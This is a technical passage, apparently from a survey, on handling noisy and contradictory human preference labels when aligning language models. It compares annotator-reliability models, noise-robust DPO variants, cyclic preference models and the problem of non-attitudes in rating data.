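| Data and objective | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.3 | 36.9 | 49.1 | 74.4 |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
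| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

Scores rose in 22 of the 24 comparisons, and half of the differences were statistically significant. The largest gains, for SimPO on HelpSteer2, mostly reverse losses caused by preference training, and three of those four scores are still lower than the model's scores before any preference training.

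Most of the benefit came from the Dawid–Skene step. For Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on MultiPref, removing that step lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 38.3% to 35.8%, almost the same as with ordinary DPO. Removing the agreement weights lowered it only to 37.5%.

Knowing which annotators were reliable may not explain RGPO's better results. The Dawid–Skene step also raised the share of MultiPref pairs dropped as ties from 12% to 29%, so RGPO trained on about a fifth fewer pairs, and the extra pairs dropped were probably the more contested ones. Huang and colleagues tested a simpler filter that removed annotations that annotators had said they were unsure about. It did worse than RGPO, but it removed only 4% of annotations. A fairer test would drop as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing those with the closest votes.

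A similar doubt applies to HelpSteer2, which has no annotator IDs. Huang and colleagues used each annotation's position in the list as a substitute, which gave six "annotators", each of which may combine ratings from many people. They found systematic differences between the positions, but RGPO models individual people only on MultiPref.

The two methods also give very different reliability estimates for MultiPref's annotators. RE-PO puts most of them close to 1, while RGPO's average is 0.65. RGPO counts failures to recognise a tie as errors, whereas RE-PO can treat a surprising vote as a close call. Neither number is a measured accuracy. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), which estimates the reliability of people who compare emotional content, makes the same point about its own figures.

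### Different tastes as well as different error rates

All these models assume that annotators are trying to report the same preference. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) instead gives each type of person their own scores for the responses and tries to infer a new person's scores from a few of their choices. Combining this with Crowd-BT would give

P(u prefers i to j) = (1 − ε_u) σ(r_u(i) − r_u(j)) + ε_u σ(r_u(j) − r_u(i)),

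where r_u contains annotator u's own scores and ε_u is that person's flip rate.

If most people prefer detailed answers and one annotator keeps choosing short ones, it is hard to tell whether that annotator has a different taste or a high error rate. Asking the same questions again helps, because the annotator's answers will contradict each other if the errors are random but not if the taste is stable.

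Dawid–Skene cannot represent differences in taste between annotators. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied it to DICES, a dataset in which many people judge whether chatbot conversations are safe. The model treated legitimate minority views as incompetence and became too confident that conversations were unsafe.

Estimating a separate set of scores for each annotator requires a lot of data. Partial pooling is a compromise that pulls each person's estimates towards the group average, most strongly for people with few labels. *PEBS* (2026) applies this to how each rater uses the scoring scale, and argues that a reward model fitted to everyone's pooled labels matches no individual. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) uses a Bradley–Terry model with annotator-specific parameters to smooth clinicians' judgements while keeping some of their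 differences.

Reliability can also vary by subject, since a good judge of code may be a poor judge of medical advice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, criticises models that give each person one reliability for every context. It also describes models that use annotators' traits, such as demographics, though these may not predict who is inconsistent. Even with a perfect model of annotators' tastes, the developer still has to decide whether to train for the average person, for particular groups or for each user.

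### What the approach needs, and what breaks it

A developer needs to know which labels came from the same person, and Anthropic-HH doesn't record this. The labels must also overlap. With one vote per pair and no other information, Dawid–Skene cannot tell a careful annotator from a careless one, because it has no other answers to compare theirs with. Crowd-BT can work with one vote per pair, but only if the same responses appear in several pairs. RE-PO avoids both requirements by comparing people's labels with the language model's preferences, so an annotator who doesn't share one of the model's biases will look unreliable.

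Reliability is hard to estimate for annotators with few labels, even when the data overlap. The lowest reliability scores in RGPO, below 0.4, mostly belonged to annotators who had judged very few pairs. A prior can prevent such extreme estimates. *E³mo-Bench* uses one with an average reliability of 83%. Under that prior, an annotator who got one of three known answers right would have an estimated reliability of 73% rather than 33%.

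Weighting votes by reliability also helps little if all annotators err at about the same rate, as the findings of Ghafouri and colleagues may suggest, because the weighted vote is then close to a majority vote.

The most serious weakness is the assumption that errors are independent. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explains that this essentially requires errors to come from mistakes or inattention rather than biases related to the content. Annotators who all trust a confident tone will make the same errors, and the model will overestimate their accuracy because they agree.

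Collusion is the extreme case. Suppose that the two weaker annotators in the earlier example copy each other, so they always agree and are still right 60% of the time. Each agrees with the good annotator on 58% of pairs, as before. Under Dawid–Skene's assumptions, two annotators can never disagree only if both are always right (or always wrong). The fitted accuracies are therefore 100% for each copier and 58% for the good annotator. When the copiers disagree with the good annotator, the model gives the copiers' label a probability of 100%, although the good annotator is right in 86% of these cases.

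*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) offers a partial remedy. It separates suspected adversaries from honest annotators, then combines the adversaries' answers into a single vote. In the example, this would stop the copiers from counting twice.

Adding annotators doesn't necessarily make the combined labels more accurate. AI judges, for example, often share training data and prompts, so they can make the same mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that even if every judge is better than chance, a method that assumes independence can keep making errors at a fixed rate no matter how many judges it uses, because the judges sometimes lean towards the wrong answer together. The paper's alternative method also models which judges tend to agree. It did better than the standard methods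 in tests with six AI judges, but it needs many items labelled by the same judges to estimate this agreement.

### Weights or new labels

Dawid–Skene has the same two parts as the framework by De Sa and colleagues. The frequencies π_t are a simple intention model, and the confusion matrices are the realization model that turns true answers into recorded ones. Modelling annotators is therefore a form of probabilistic repair in which each annotator is a hidden cause of errors in many rows. PClean treated flight websites the same way, and HoloClean can also take a row's source into account.

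The two views differ on whether to overwrite labels. In the three-annotator example, a repair would store "A is better" as the pair's label. If the developer instead trains a Bradley–Terry model on both labels for that pair, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the gap between the two scores settles at log 4 (about 1.4) and doesn't keep growing.

By this test, Crowd-BT and RE-PO model annotators without repairing the data, though they can have much the same effect as a repair. One prompt in RE-PO's training data asked only for a category number. The preferred response gave the right number, then invented and answered further questions. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% chance that this label was correct, so 96.3% of the training weight went to the opposite preference. The stored label didn't change, and RE-PO could recalculate the weight as its other estimates improved.

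RGPO is closer to repair, because it replaces the votes with an inferred label and removes the pairs it considers tied. If a developer later discovers that two annotators were copying each other, only someone who has the original votes, and not just the inferred labels, can fit the model again.

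## Training that tolerates wrong labels

A developer can correct for wrong labels without finding any of them. Suppose annotators recorded the more detailed response as better in 68% of comparisons, and a fifth of all labels were flipped at random. If p is the true share of comparisons in which the more detailed response was better, then 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.68, which gives p = 0.8.

A noise-robust loss builds this kind of calculation into training. It needs no annotator IDs or repeated judgements, so a developer can use it on Anthropic-HH, where rules against reversals and cycles flag almost nothing. The developer keeps every record and doesn't risk overwriting a correct label, but has to make an assumption about how the errors arise.

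### Label smoothing in conservative DPO

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, trains on both versions of every record. If L(recorded) is the DPO loss for the stored label and L(reversed) is the loss with the two responses swapped, then

L_cDPO = (1 − ε) L(recorded) + ε L(reversed).

This is label smoothing. As in the earlier three-annotator example, training on both labels stops the margin on a record from growing without limit.

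But smoothing doesn't undo the flips. Suppose everyone prefers A to B and a fifth of the labels are flipped. Plain DPO fits an 80% chance that A wins. cDPO treats the labels as if annotators had flipped another 20% at random, so it fits 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, which is further from the true 100%.

### Deriving the rDPO correction

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it. To see which weights work, let L₊ be the loss on the correct label and L₋ the loss on its reverse, and consider a L(recorded) − b L(reversed). The record is correct with probability 1 − ε, which gives aL₊ − bL₋, and flipped with probability ε, which gives aL₋ − bL₊. The average is

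[(1 − ε)a − εb] L₊ + [εa − (1 − ε)b] L₋.

For this to equal the clean loss L₊, the first bracket must be 1 and the second must be 0. The solution is a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = ε/(1 − 2ε), so the robust DPO (rDPO) loss is

L_rDPO = [(1 − ε) L(recorded) − ε L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.2, the weights are 1.33 and 0.33. For the dog record, with a margin of two in favour of the dog bed, the clean loss is 0.13. The rDPO loss is −0.54 if the label is correct and 2.79 if it is wrong, so the expected rDPO loss is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, the same as the clean loss.

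The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the model towards the better response in this example. A negative number means the loss pushes the model towards the worse one.

| Loss | Correct label | Wrong label | Average, with a fifth of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | −0.88 | −0.08 |
| cDPO | −0.08 | −0.68 | −0.20 |
| rDPO | 0.45 | −1.21 | 0.12 |

On average, rDPO pushes exactly as hard as DPO would on clean labels, but a single wrong label does more damage under rDPO than under DPO. The correction works only because correct labels also push harder and outnumber wrong ones four to one, so it depends on having many records that bear on the same question. A large model that can memorise individual records is a problem because, under rDPO, the push on a record never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33 in this case, however well the model already fits it.

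### The price of a high flip rate

The average is right at any flip rate below one half, but individual records scatter more widely around it as ε grows. The variance that flips add to a record's loss is

ε(1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε)² × (L₋ − L₊)².

As ε approaches one half, the recorded label becomes almost as likely to be wrong as right. The loss depends only on the difference between these two probabilities, which shrinks towards zero. Dividing by 1 − 2ε scales that difference back up but also magnifies the noise. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many records as DPO needs on clean data.

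| Flip rate | Weight on recorded label | Weight on reversed label | Records needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 0.13 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 5.50 | 4.50 | 100 |

The result holds for a simplified model whose preferences depend linearly on fixed features. For full neural networks, the bound on the error does not shrink to zero, no matter how much data there is. Im and Li's *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* is more realistic in another respect, because it analyses training that stops after a limited number of steps.

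In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and the researchers randomly flipped 40% of them. After 1,000 steps, rDPO's average score was 0.99 out of 1, the same as DPO on clean labels. On the noisy labels, DPO scored 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. The experiment is close to an ideal case for rDPO because one measurable quality determined every label before the flips.

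Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) ran a harder test in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgements, after flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. Against a model trained with DPO on clean labels, rDPO won 45.3% of comparisons on average, plain DPO 40.7% and cDPO 36.8%. So rDPO recovered about half of the performance lost to the flipped labels, while cDPO's smoothing gave worse results than plain DPO.

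Luo and colleagues' simulations help explain why the gain is limited. Random flips made DPO's estimates of people's preferences less accurate, and rDPO cut the overall error from 0.63 to 0.41. But rDPO left the error in the estimate's direction unchanged, where direction means which features people prefer and in what proportion. Random flips turn an 80% preference into a 68% preference, which still favours the same response, so plain DPO already had the order and rDPO only restored the strength of the preference.

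### Hölder-DPO and labels the model finds incredible

Under DPO, cDPO and rDPO, a label influences training most when it most strongly contradicts the model's prediction. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) argue that a robust loss should be redescending, meaning that a data point's influence eventually falls back to zero as the point moves further from the model's prediction. They prove that DPO, cDPO, rDPO and two other variants lack this property, and propose a loss that has it, Hölder-DPO.

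Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. With the researchers' default setting, the loss on one record is

2p³ − 3p²,

and its pull on the margin is 6p²(1 − p)². The pull is 0.375 when the model is undecided, 0.07 when the margin is two against the label, and 0.002 when it is four against. DPO's pulls in the same cases are 0.5, 0.88 and 0.98. For the dog record, a correct label and a wrong one now pull equally hard, so the correct majority wins.

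This version of the loss also works when the flip rate is unknown. The loss on a label and the loss on its reverse always add up to −1, so with a flip rate of ε, the average loss is (1 − 2ε) times the clean loss, minus ε. It has its minimum in the same place as the clean loss. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) bases another training method, SymPO, on symmetric losses of this kind.

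However, a symmetric loss keeps only the direction of a preference. If 60% of people really prefer A, the average loss keeps falling as the margin for A grows, so the best fit treats A as certain to win. Fujisawa and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a perfect model would give almost no probability to flipped labels. That assumption is reasonable if every comparison has a clear answer, but much preference data includes many comparisons that don't.

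### Estimating how many labels are wrong

Because Hölder-DPO largely ignores flipped labels, the trained model should give them low probabilities. Fujisawa and colleagues use this to estimate the flip rate. With the default setting, their formula simplifies to

ε̂ = 1 − mean(p²) × mean(p) / mean(p³),

where the averages run over all recorded labels. If the model gives probability 1 to 80% of the labels and 0 to the rest, the estimate is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.8 = 0.2, as it should be. The method then marks that share of the records, those with the lowest p, as mislabelled.

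On film reviews, the estimates were accurate up to a flip rate of 0.2 and then levelled off. When the true rate was 0.4, the default setting gave an estimate of 0.24, and 93% of the records it marked were real flips, so it caught 55% of all the flips. A different setting gave an estimate of 0.41 and caught 86% of the flips, but only 83% of the records it marked were real flips. A developer who doesn't know the flip rate has no obvious way to choose between the settings.

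Detection of flipped labels was nearly perfect on Golden HH, a version of Anthropic-HH in which GPT-4 rewrote the poor responses. But its preferred responses are usually far better than the rejected ones, which makes flips easy to spot. On multilingual conversations with 40% of labels flipped, Hölder-DPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate to 63.1%, compared with 58.0% for DPO and 57.4% for rDPO.

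The method estimated that about 25% of the labels in the original Anthropic-HH data, with no added flips, were wrong. Removing the records it marked improved every training method that Fujisawa and colleagues tried. Plain DPO on the remaining records beat Hölder-DPO on the full dataset.

However, the 25% figure probably isn't a count of flipped labels. When the researchers read the removed records, they often found requests that a model should refuse, where both responses supplied the information. Reversing those labels would not help. The formula can also count close comparisons as errors. If no label were wrong, but the model gave half of them a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, the estimate would still be 13%. The estimate measures how uneven the model's confidence is, and flipped labels are only one cause of that unevenness.

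### A flip chance for each record

rDPO uses one flip rate for the whole dataset, although people make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), which Xu and colleagues introduced in *When Human Preferences Flip* at the AAAI 2026 conference, predicts a separate rate ε_x for each record from the features described earlier, such as the lengths of the responses. Its loss is

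−log[ (1 − ε_x) p + ε_x (1 − p) ],

which is the negative log of Crowd-BT's formula, with a flip rate for each record instead of a reliability for each annotator.

Unlike a symmetric loss, this loss preserves the strength of preferences, and it also limits the damage from extreme cases. At a flip rate of 0.2, a label's pull falls from 0.23 when the model's scores contradict it by two points to 0.05 when they contradict it by four.

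Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO by flipping labels according to features of the text. The table shows results for Pythia-1B. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the model ranked correctly, and win rates are against the model before preference training.

| Method | UltraFeedback accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | UltraFeedback win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flips | Golden HH win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
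|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 51.9 | 67.0 | 64.4 | 87.0 | 26.9 |
| cDPO | 67.2 | 53.9 | 66.7 | 67.1 | 88.4 | 49.1 |
| rDPO | 70.1 | 47.7 | 65.6 | 57.8 | 77.3 | 54.1 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 70.8 | 66.9 | 69.8 | 88.7 | 78.6 |

With 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO was far more accurate than the other methods, and rDPO did worse than guessing on UltraFeedback. The larger models showed the same pattern. Llama-3.1-8B won 68.5% of comparisons when trained with FA-DPO and 56.1% when trained with DPO.

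However, the flips suited the method well. Xu and colleagues scored each record with a logistic model and flipped those above a threshold, and FA-DPO also uses a logistic model to estimate its flip rates. They made the task harder by letting FA-DPO use only the length features, but these alone predicted the true flip probabilities with a correlation of 0.94. Human errors are unlikely to follow such a simple rule. When no flips were added and FA-DPO had only the dataset's own errors to find, its win rates were about the same as DPO's.

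Xu and colleagues' theory has the same gap. They prove that the language model learns the right preferences if the flip rates are right, and that the flip rates converge to the right values if the language model's preferences are right. In practice, both start out wrong, so the order of training matters. On Golden HH with 20% flips, training the flip model first raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%.

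### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the developer knows ε and suggest choosing it by cross-validation. Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, point out that cross-validation requires clean validation data. Their method, which finds and flips suspect labels, needs only about 50 trusted labels to start. Estimating a 20% flip rate from 50 trusted labels would give a standard error of nearly six percentage points.

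An error of that size matters. In the opening example, annotators chose the detailed response 68% of the time, and the true share was 80%. A developer who assumes a flip rate of 0.1 would calculate a true share of 73%, and one who assumes 0.3 would calculate 95%. At 0.35 the result is an impossible 110%, and under rDPO the margin would grow without limit. Overestimating the flip rate is therefore more dangerous than underestimating it. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, when no labels were flipped, rDPO's error was 0.45 and DPO's was 0.16.

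The developer could estimate the flip rate from preference records held out of training. A model that has memorised some wrong labels reproduces them, so an estimate from its training records would be too low. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) therefore trains a reward model on four-fifths of the comparisons, freezes it, and estimates the flip rate on the rest. It is still difficult to tell flips from close calls.

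Some training methods are less sensitive to errors in the estimated rate of wrong labels. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies a similar correction to reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. The correction subtracts one constant from every reward and divides the result by another, so a moderately wrong estimate changes the size of each update, but the better response still gets the higher reward.

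### Errors that point the same way

Random flips partly cancel out, but a bias shared by many annotators doesn't. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a case where conditions that affect many annotators at once raise the chance that one response is preferred over another from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits the data perfectly learns 53%, and more data from the same annotators would only make that estimate more precise.

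rDPO would enlarge the bias. With an assumed flip rate of 0.2, it turns 53% into (0.53 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 55%, and with 0.4 it turns it into 65%. The correction stretches every departure from an even split, whatever caused it.

Luo and colleagues tested this kind of error by making label flips depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The estimates from DPO and rDPO were both about 34 degrees away from the true direction. The best of the methods they tested, including the robust ones, was off by 32 degrees, while training on the correct labels gave an error of 9 degrees.

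A developer can model biased errors. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows two flip rates for each record, one for each direction, so the model can represent annotators who wrongly favour the longer response more often than the shorter one. But the ideal correction then depends on the true preference probabilities, which the developer is trying to learn.

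Deliberate attacks are worse because the attacker chooses which labels to flip. Under DPO, flipping a label changes its push on the margin by exactly one unit, whatever the margin is. In simple models, an attacker can therefore work out the effect of each flip in advance and pick the most useful ones. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) defends against this by removing the K records with the greatest potential effect, or by reducing their weight. This protects the model but also removes or down-weights some informative, honestly labelled records.

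### Where robust training becomes cleaning

Removing K records and deleting the labels that Hölder-DPO ranks lowest are both forms of data cleaning. Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, comes close to data cleaning too. It gives every record a weight w between 0 and 1, and uses FA-DPO's loss with 1 − w in place of the flip rate. The method trains on the label as given at w = 1, ignores the record at w = 0.5, and trains on the reversed label at w = 0. A penalty keeps w at 1 unless the model's prediction clearly contradicts the label.

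Such methods face a basic limit when each pair has only one label. Luo and colleagues prove that even a developer who knows the true scores, and considers a flip as likely as a correct label, will misjudge whether a label is a flip with probability at least 1 / (1 + e^|d|), where d is the difference between the pair's true scores. At a difference of two, the error rate is 12%. To identify every flip among 20,000 records, the differences would have to be around ten, which corresponds to preferring one response more than 99.99% of the time.

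In simulations where only clear-cut comparisons had flipped labels, 91% of the records that RW-DPO marked as suspect had actually been flipped. On the language model, at most 50% had, and the method caught fewer than a third of the flips. Even so, as the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%, RW-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on clean labels stayed between 53% and 55%, while plain DPO's fell from 46% to 35%.

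PLC-DPO, Cho and colleagues' method that sorts labels into clean, flipped and tied, did about as well as RW-DPO in the same test, with an average win rate of 54.0% against 54.1%. But Luo and colleagues found that PLC-DPO's corrections were spread evenly over flipped and unflipped records. Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were added. Much of their advantage may therefore come from restraining the model's confidence in general, so a better win rate is weak evidence that a method has identified which labels are wrong.

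## When a contradiction is not an error

Cleaning labels, modelling annotators and training with a noise-robust loss mostly rest on the assumption that a contradiction means someone made a mistake. Critics object that people who are each consistent can still give contradictory answers as a group, in which case a repair overwrites honest answers. They also object that some answers express no preference, so there is no correct label for a repair to restore.

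### Three people who made no mistake

In the earlier example of a majority cycle, known as Condorcet's paradox, three consistent annotators rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Repairing the pooled votes means imposing one ranking on everybody. The table shows the result if the developer picks A, B, C.

| Annotator's ranking | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? | Votes the repair overrules |
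|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A | 0 |
| B, C, A | B | B | C | 2 |
| C, A, B | A | C | C | 2 |

The repair flips four of the nine votes. Choosing either of the other two annotators' rankings would also require four flips, so the votes give no reason to keep one person's opinion over another's. A developer who treated the repaired data as the truth would estimate a flip rate of 44%, when the real rate is zero.

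Deleting a label isn't much better. Suppose the developer has stored only the three majority labels and deletes "C over A" to break the cycle. The remaining labels put A over B and B over C, so a reward model trained on them will score A above C, even though two of the three people preferred C.

### How often majorities form a cycle

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study when a reward model can represent majority preferences, meaning only that it gives the higher score, by any margin, to whichever of two responses the majority prefers. If there are no ties, such a model exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

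When the population shares of the six possible rankings of three responses were drawn at random, about 6% of the mixes produced a cycle. The risk grows with the number of responses. If three annotators each pick a ranking at random, any three responses have a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. Ten responses contain 120 triples, so between six and seven of them would be cyclic on average. Liu and colleagues prove that with three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as responses are added.

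Liu and colleagues' theorem also covers a less artificial case, the Luce model, in which each response has a weight. An annotator picks a first choice at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, then picks a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. They conclude that, with high probability, reward models will fail to represent human preferences.

That conclusion is too strong for the Luce model. Under this model, the share of the population that prefers response i to response j is λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λ as the score, and it can't produce a cycle. The cycles in the theorem arise because a fixed panel of annotators judges ever more responses, and small panels often misjudge which of two closely matched responses the population prefers. With enough annotators and unequal weights λ, the cycles would disappear.

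The 6% figure doesn't have this problem, because it describes whole populations. But it is calculated as if every mix of opinions were equally likely, and real annotators mostly agree that shopping advice is better than nonsense. Neither result comes from preference data, so neither refutes the common view in work on crowdsourced rankings that most cycles are noise. But both show that a cycle among majority labels is poor evidence against any particular annotator.

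### Models that can represent a cycle

A single score per response can't represent a cycle, but two numbers can. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, which introduces the General Preference Model. In its smallest version, each response gets two numbers, a and b, and the log-odds of preferring response i to response j are

s(i, j) = a_i b_j − b_i a_j.

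If b is 1 for every response, s(i, j) reduces to a_i − a_j, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If instead every pair (a, b) lies on a circle of radius one, s(i, j) is the sine of the angle from i to j, so each response beats those less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to those less than half a turn behind. If A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and the scores are multiplied by 0.8, each response beats the next with a probability of two-thirds, as in Condorcet's example. The full model uses several circles and learns from the prompt how much each one should count.

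The circle creates a new difficulty. Suppose a fourth response, D, is better than A, B and C. It would have to sit less than half a turn behind all three, which is impossible when they are spread around the whole circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that extra circles can make room for D in some cases. For any fixed number of circles, however, there are cycles that leave no room for it. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) therefore adds an ordinary score r to the cyclic term:

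s(i, j) = (r_i − r_j) + c(i, j).

D gets a high r. HodgeRank splits recorded votes the same way, but HRC learns the split from the text of the responses and can apply it to responses that nobody has compared.

On four test sets made of cycles, the General Preference Model predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley–Terry models scored between 50% and 63%. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because any ranking must get at least one comparison in a three-way cycle wrong, which limits a single-score model to 67%.

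The advantage is much smaller on ordinary preference tests. Zhang and colleagues reported a gain of 7.4 points over Bradley–Terry on RewardBench with a small base model. Huang, Li and colleagues trained both kinds of model themselves, on a later version of the training data, and found a gain of 1.2 points. On the harder RewardBench 2, HRC beat the better of the two older models by 1.2 points with a small base model and 0.9 with a larger one.

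HRC's gains are so small that design details can affect results as much as HRC itself. One version of the larger model improved by 0.6 points when the researchers removed a constraint meant to keep ranking information out of the cyclic part. Even with the constraint, the cyclic part probably contains some ranking information, because the learned vectors don't average to zero as the theory requires. So a developer can't use the size of the cyclic part to measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

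### Where the test cycles came from

Zhang and colleagues built the cycles in these tests from separate ratings, not from people who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The ratings came from UltraFeedback, which scores each response for following instructions, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses where, for example, A was more honest than B, B was more helpful than C, and C was more honest than A. They then recorded the winner of each comparison and left out the criterion. Each of the four test sets contains 216 to 363 instances. Huang and colleagues made the cycles for their synthetic tests in much the same way, using a different criterion for each comparison.

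These tests show that the models can learn a cycle when one is present, but they don't measure how often annotators produce one. They also suggest a simpler remedy, which is to keep the column that records each comparison's criterion and train one ordinary reward model per criterion. In the example, C is more honest than A, and A is more honest than B, which is a consistent ranking by honesty. The contradiction appears only when that column is dropped, so a developer who kept it would have nothing to repair.

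Mixed criteria could still cause cycles in real data. An annotator asked only which response is "better" may judge one pair by accuracy and the next by tone, and the record won't show the switch.

### What to do when no response is best

A model that represents a cycle still doesn't determine what a chatbot should say. If the chatbot always answered A, two-thirds of Condorcet's annotators would prefer C. Training against a reward model tends to produce this kind of fixed choice. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two options that each appeal to half the population. A tiny error in the reward model makes one score slightly higher, and the trained system then gives almost everyone that option.

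Swamy and colleagues propose aiming instead for the minimax winner, a mix of responses that no alternative beats more than half the time. In Condorcet's example, the mix is A, B and C, each a third of the time. Their algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), has the system generate several attempts and compares them using a preference function, such as an AI judge. Each attempt's reward is the share of the others that it beats. When a response becomes too common, the responses that beat it therefore earn more reward. They prove that the average of the system's successive versions approaches the minimax winner.

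The five annotators split 4–1 for A over B, 4–1 for B over C and 3–2 for C over A. The Kemeny ranking of their votes puts C last, while the minimax winner is a mix that serves A 43% of the time, B 14% and C 43%. If the votes are noisy reports of a single truth and the flip rate is 0.2, the Kemeny ranking is 86% likely to be right, and the minimax mix would often serve the worst response. If the votes reflect different tastes, repairing them would deny C to the majority who preferred it to A. We can't tell from the vote totals alone which description is correct.

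Tests of SPO support the theory in simple settings. With three artificial populations and three options, SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly, while training with a reward model settled on a single option. In a simulated control task with cyclic preferences, the position where a four-legged robot finished its attempts moved around a circle during training, which on average matches the even spread of directions that the theory predicts. None of the experiments used language models. When the researchers flipped some comparisons at random, SPO matched the reward model on some tasks and did worse on others. Fitting a reward model averages out some of the noise, a step the SPO experiments didn't include.

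### Answers with no preference behind them

The second objection concerns people who contradict themselves. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question, asked at different times, were only weakly related. He concluded that many had no opinion and had answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that preference data contain many such answers, which they call non-attitudes.

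One study compared similar items that the same annotator had rated on a 100-point scale, and counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9%). In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 240 of 673 were (35.7%). The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

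Some of these contradictions may not be errors. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical responses. In the others, the annotator was scoring different text, so a gap of 15 points could be fair. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold but a pool of 43,933 pairs gives a rate of 55%.

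The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It comes from seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the researchers themselves judged one request more harmful than the other. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings differed by more than 15 points in the direction the researchers expected. Their stricter count includes only ratings that went clearly the wrong way or differed by more than 30 points on equivalent requests, which leaves 78 contradictions (11.6%).

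In one of the remaining cases, an annotator scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and an equivalent request in different words at 0. On the three pairs of equivalent requests, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

To find out what such contradictions mean, Ghafouri and colleagues read the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and chatbot were all the same. They sorted the cases into four types, each with its own treatment.

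| Type of answer | Example, with one annotator's ratings | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference exists | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50, 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
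| Measurement artefact: confusion or failure to read | A reply that merely repeats the prompt: 47, 1 | 4 | Fix the form or screen annotators |
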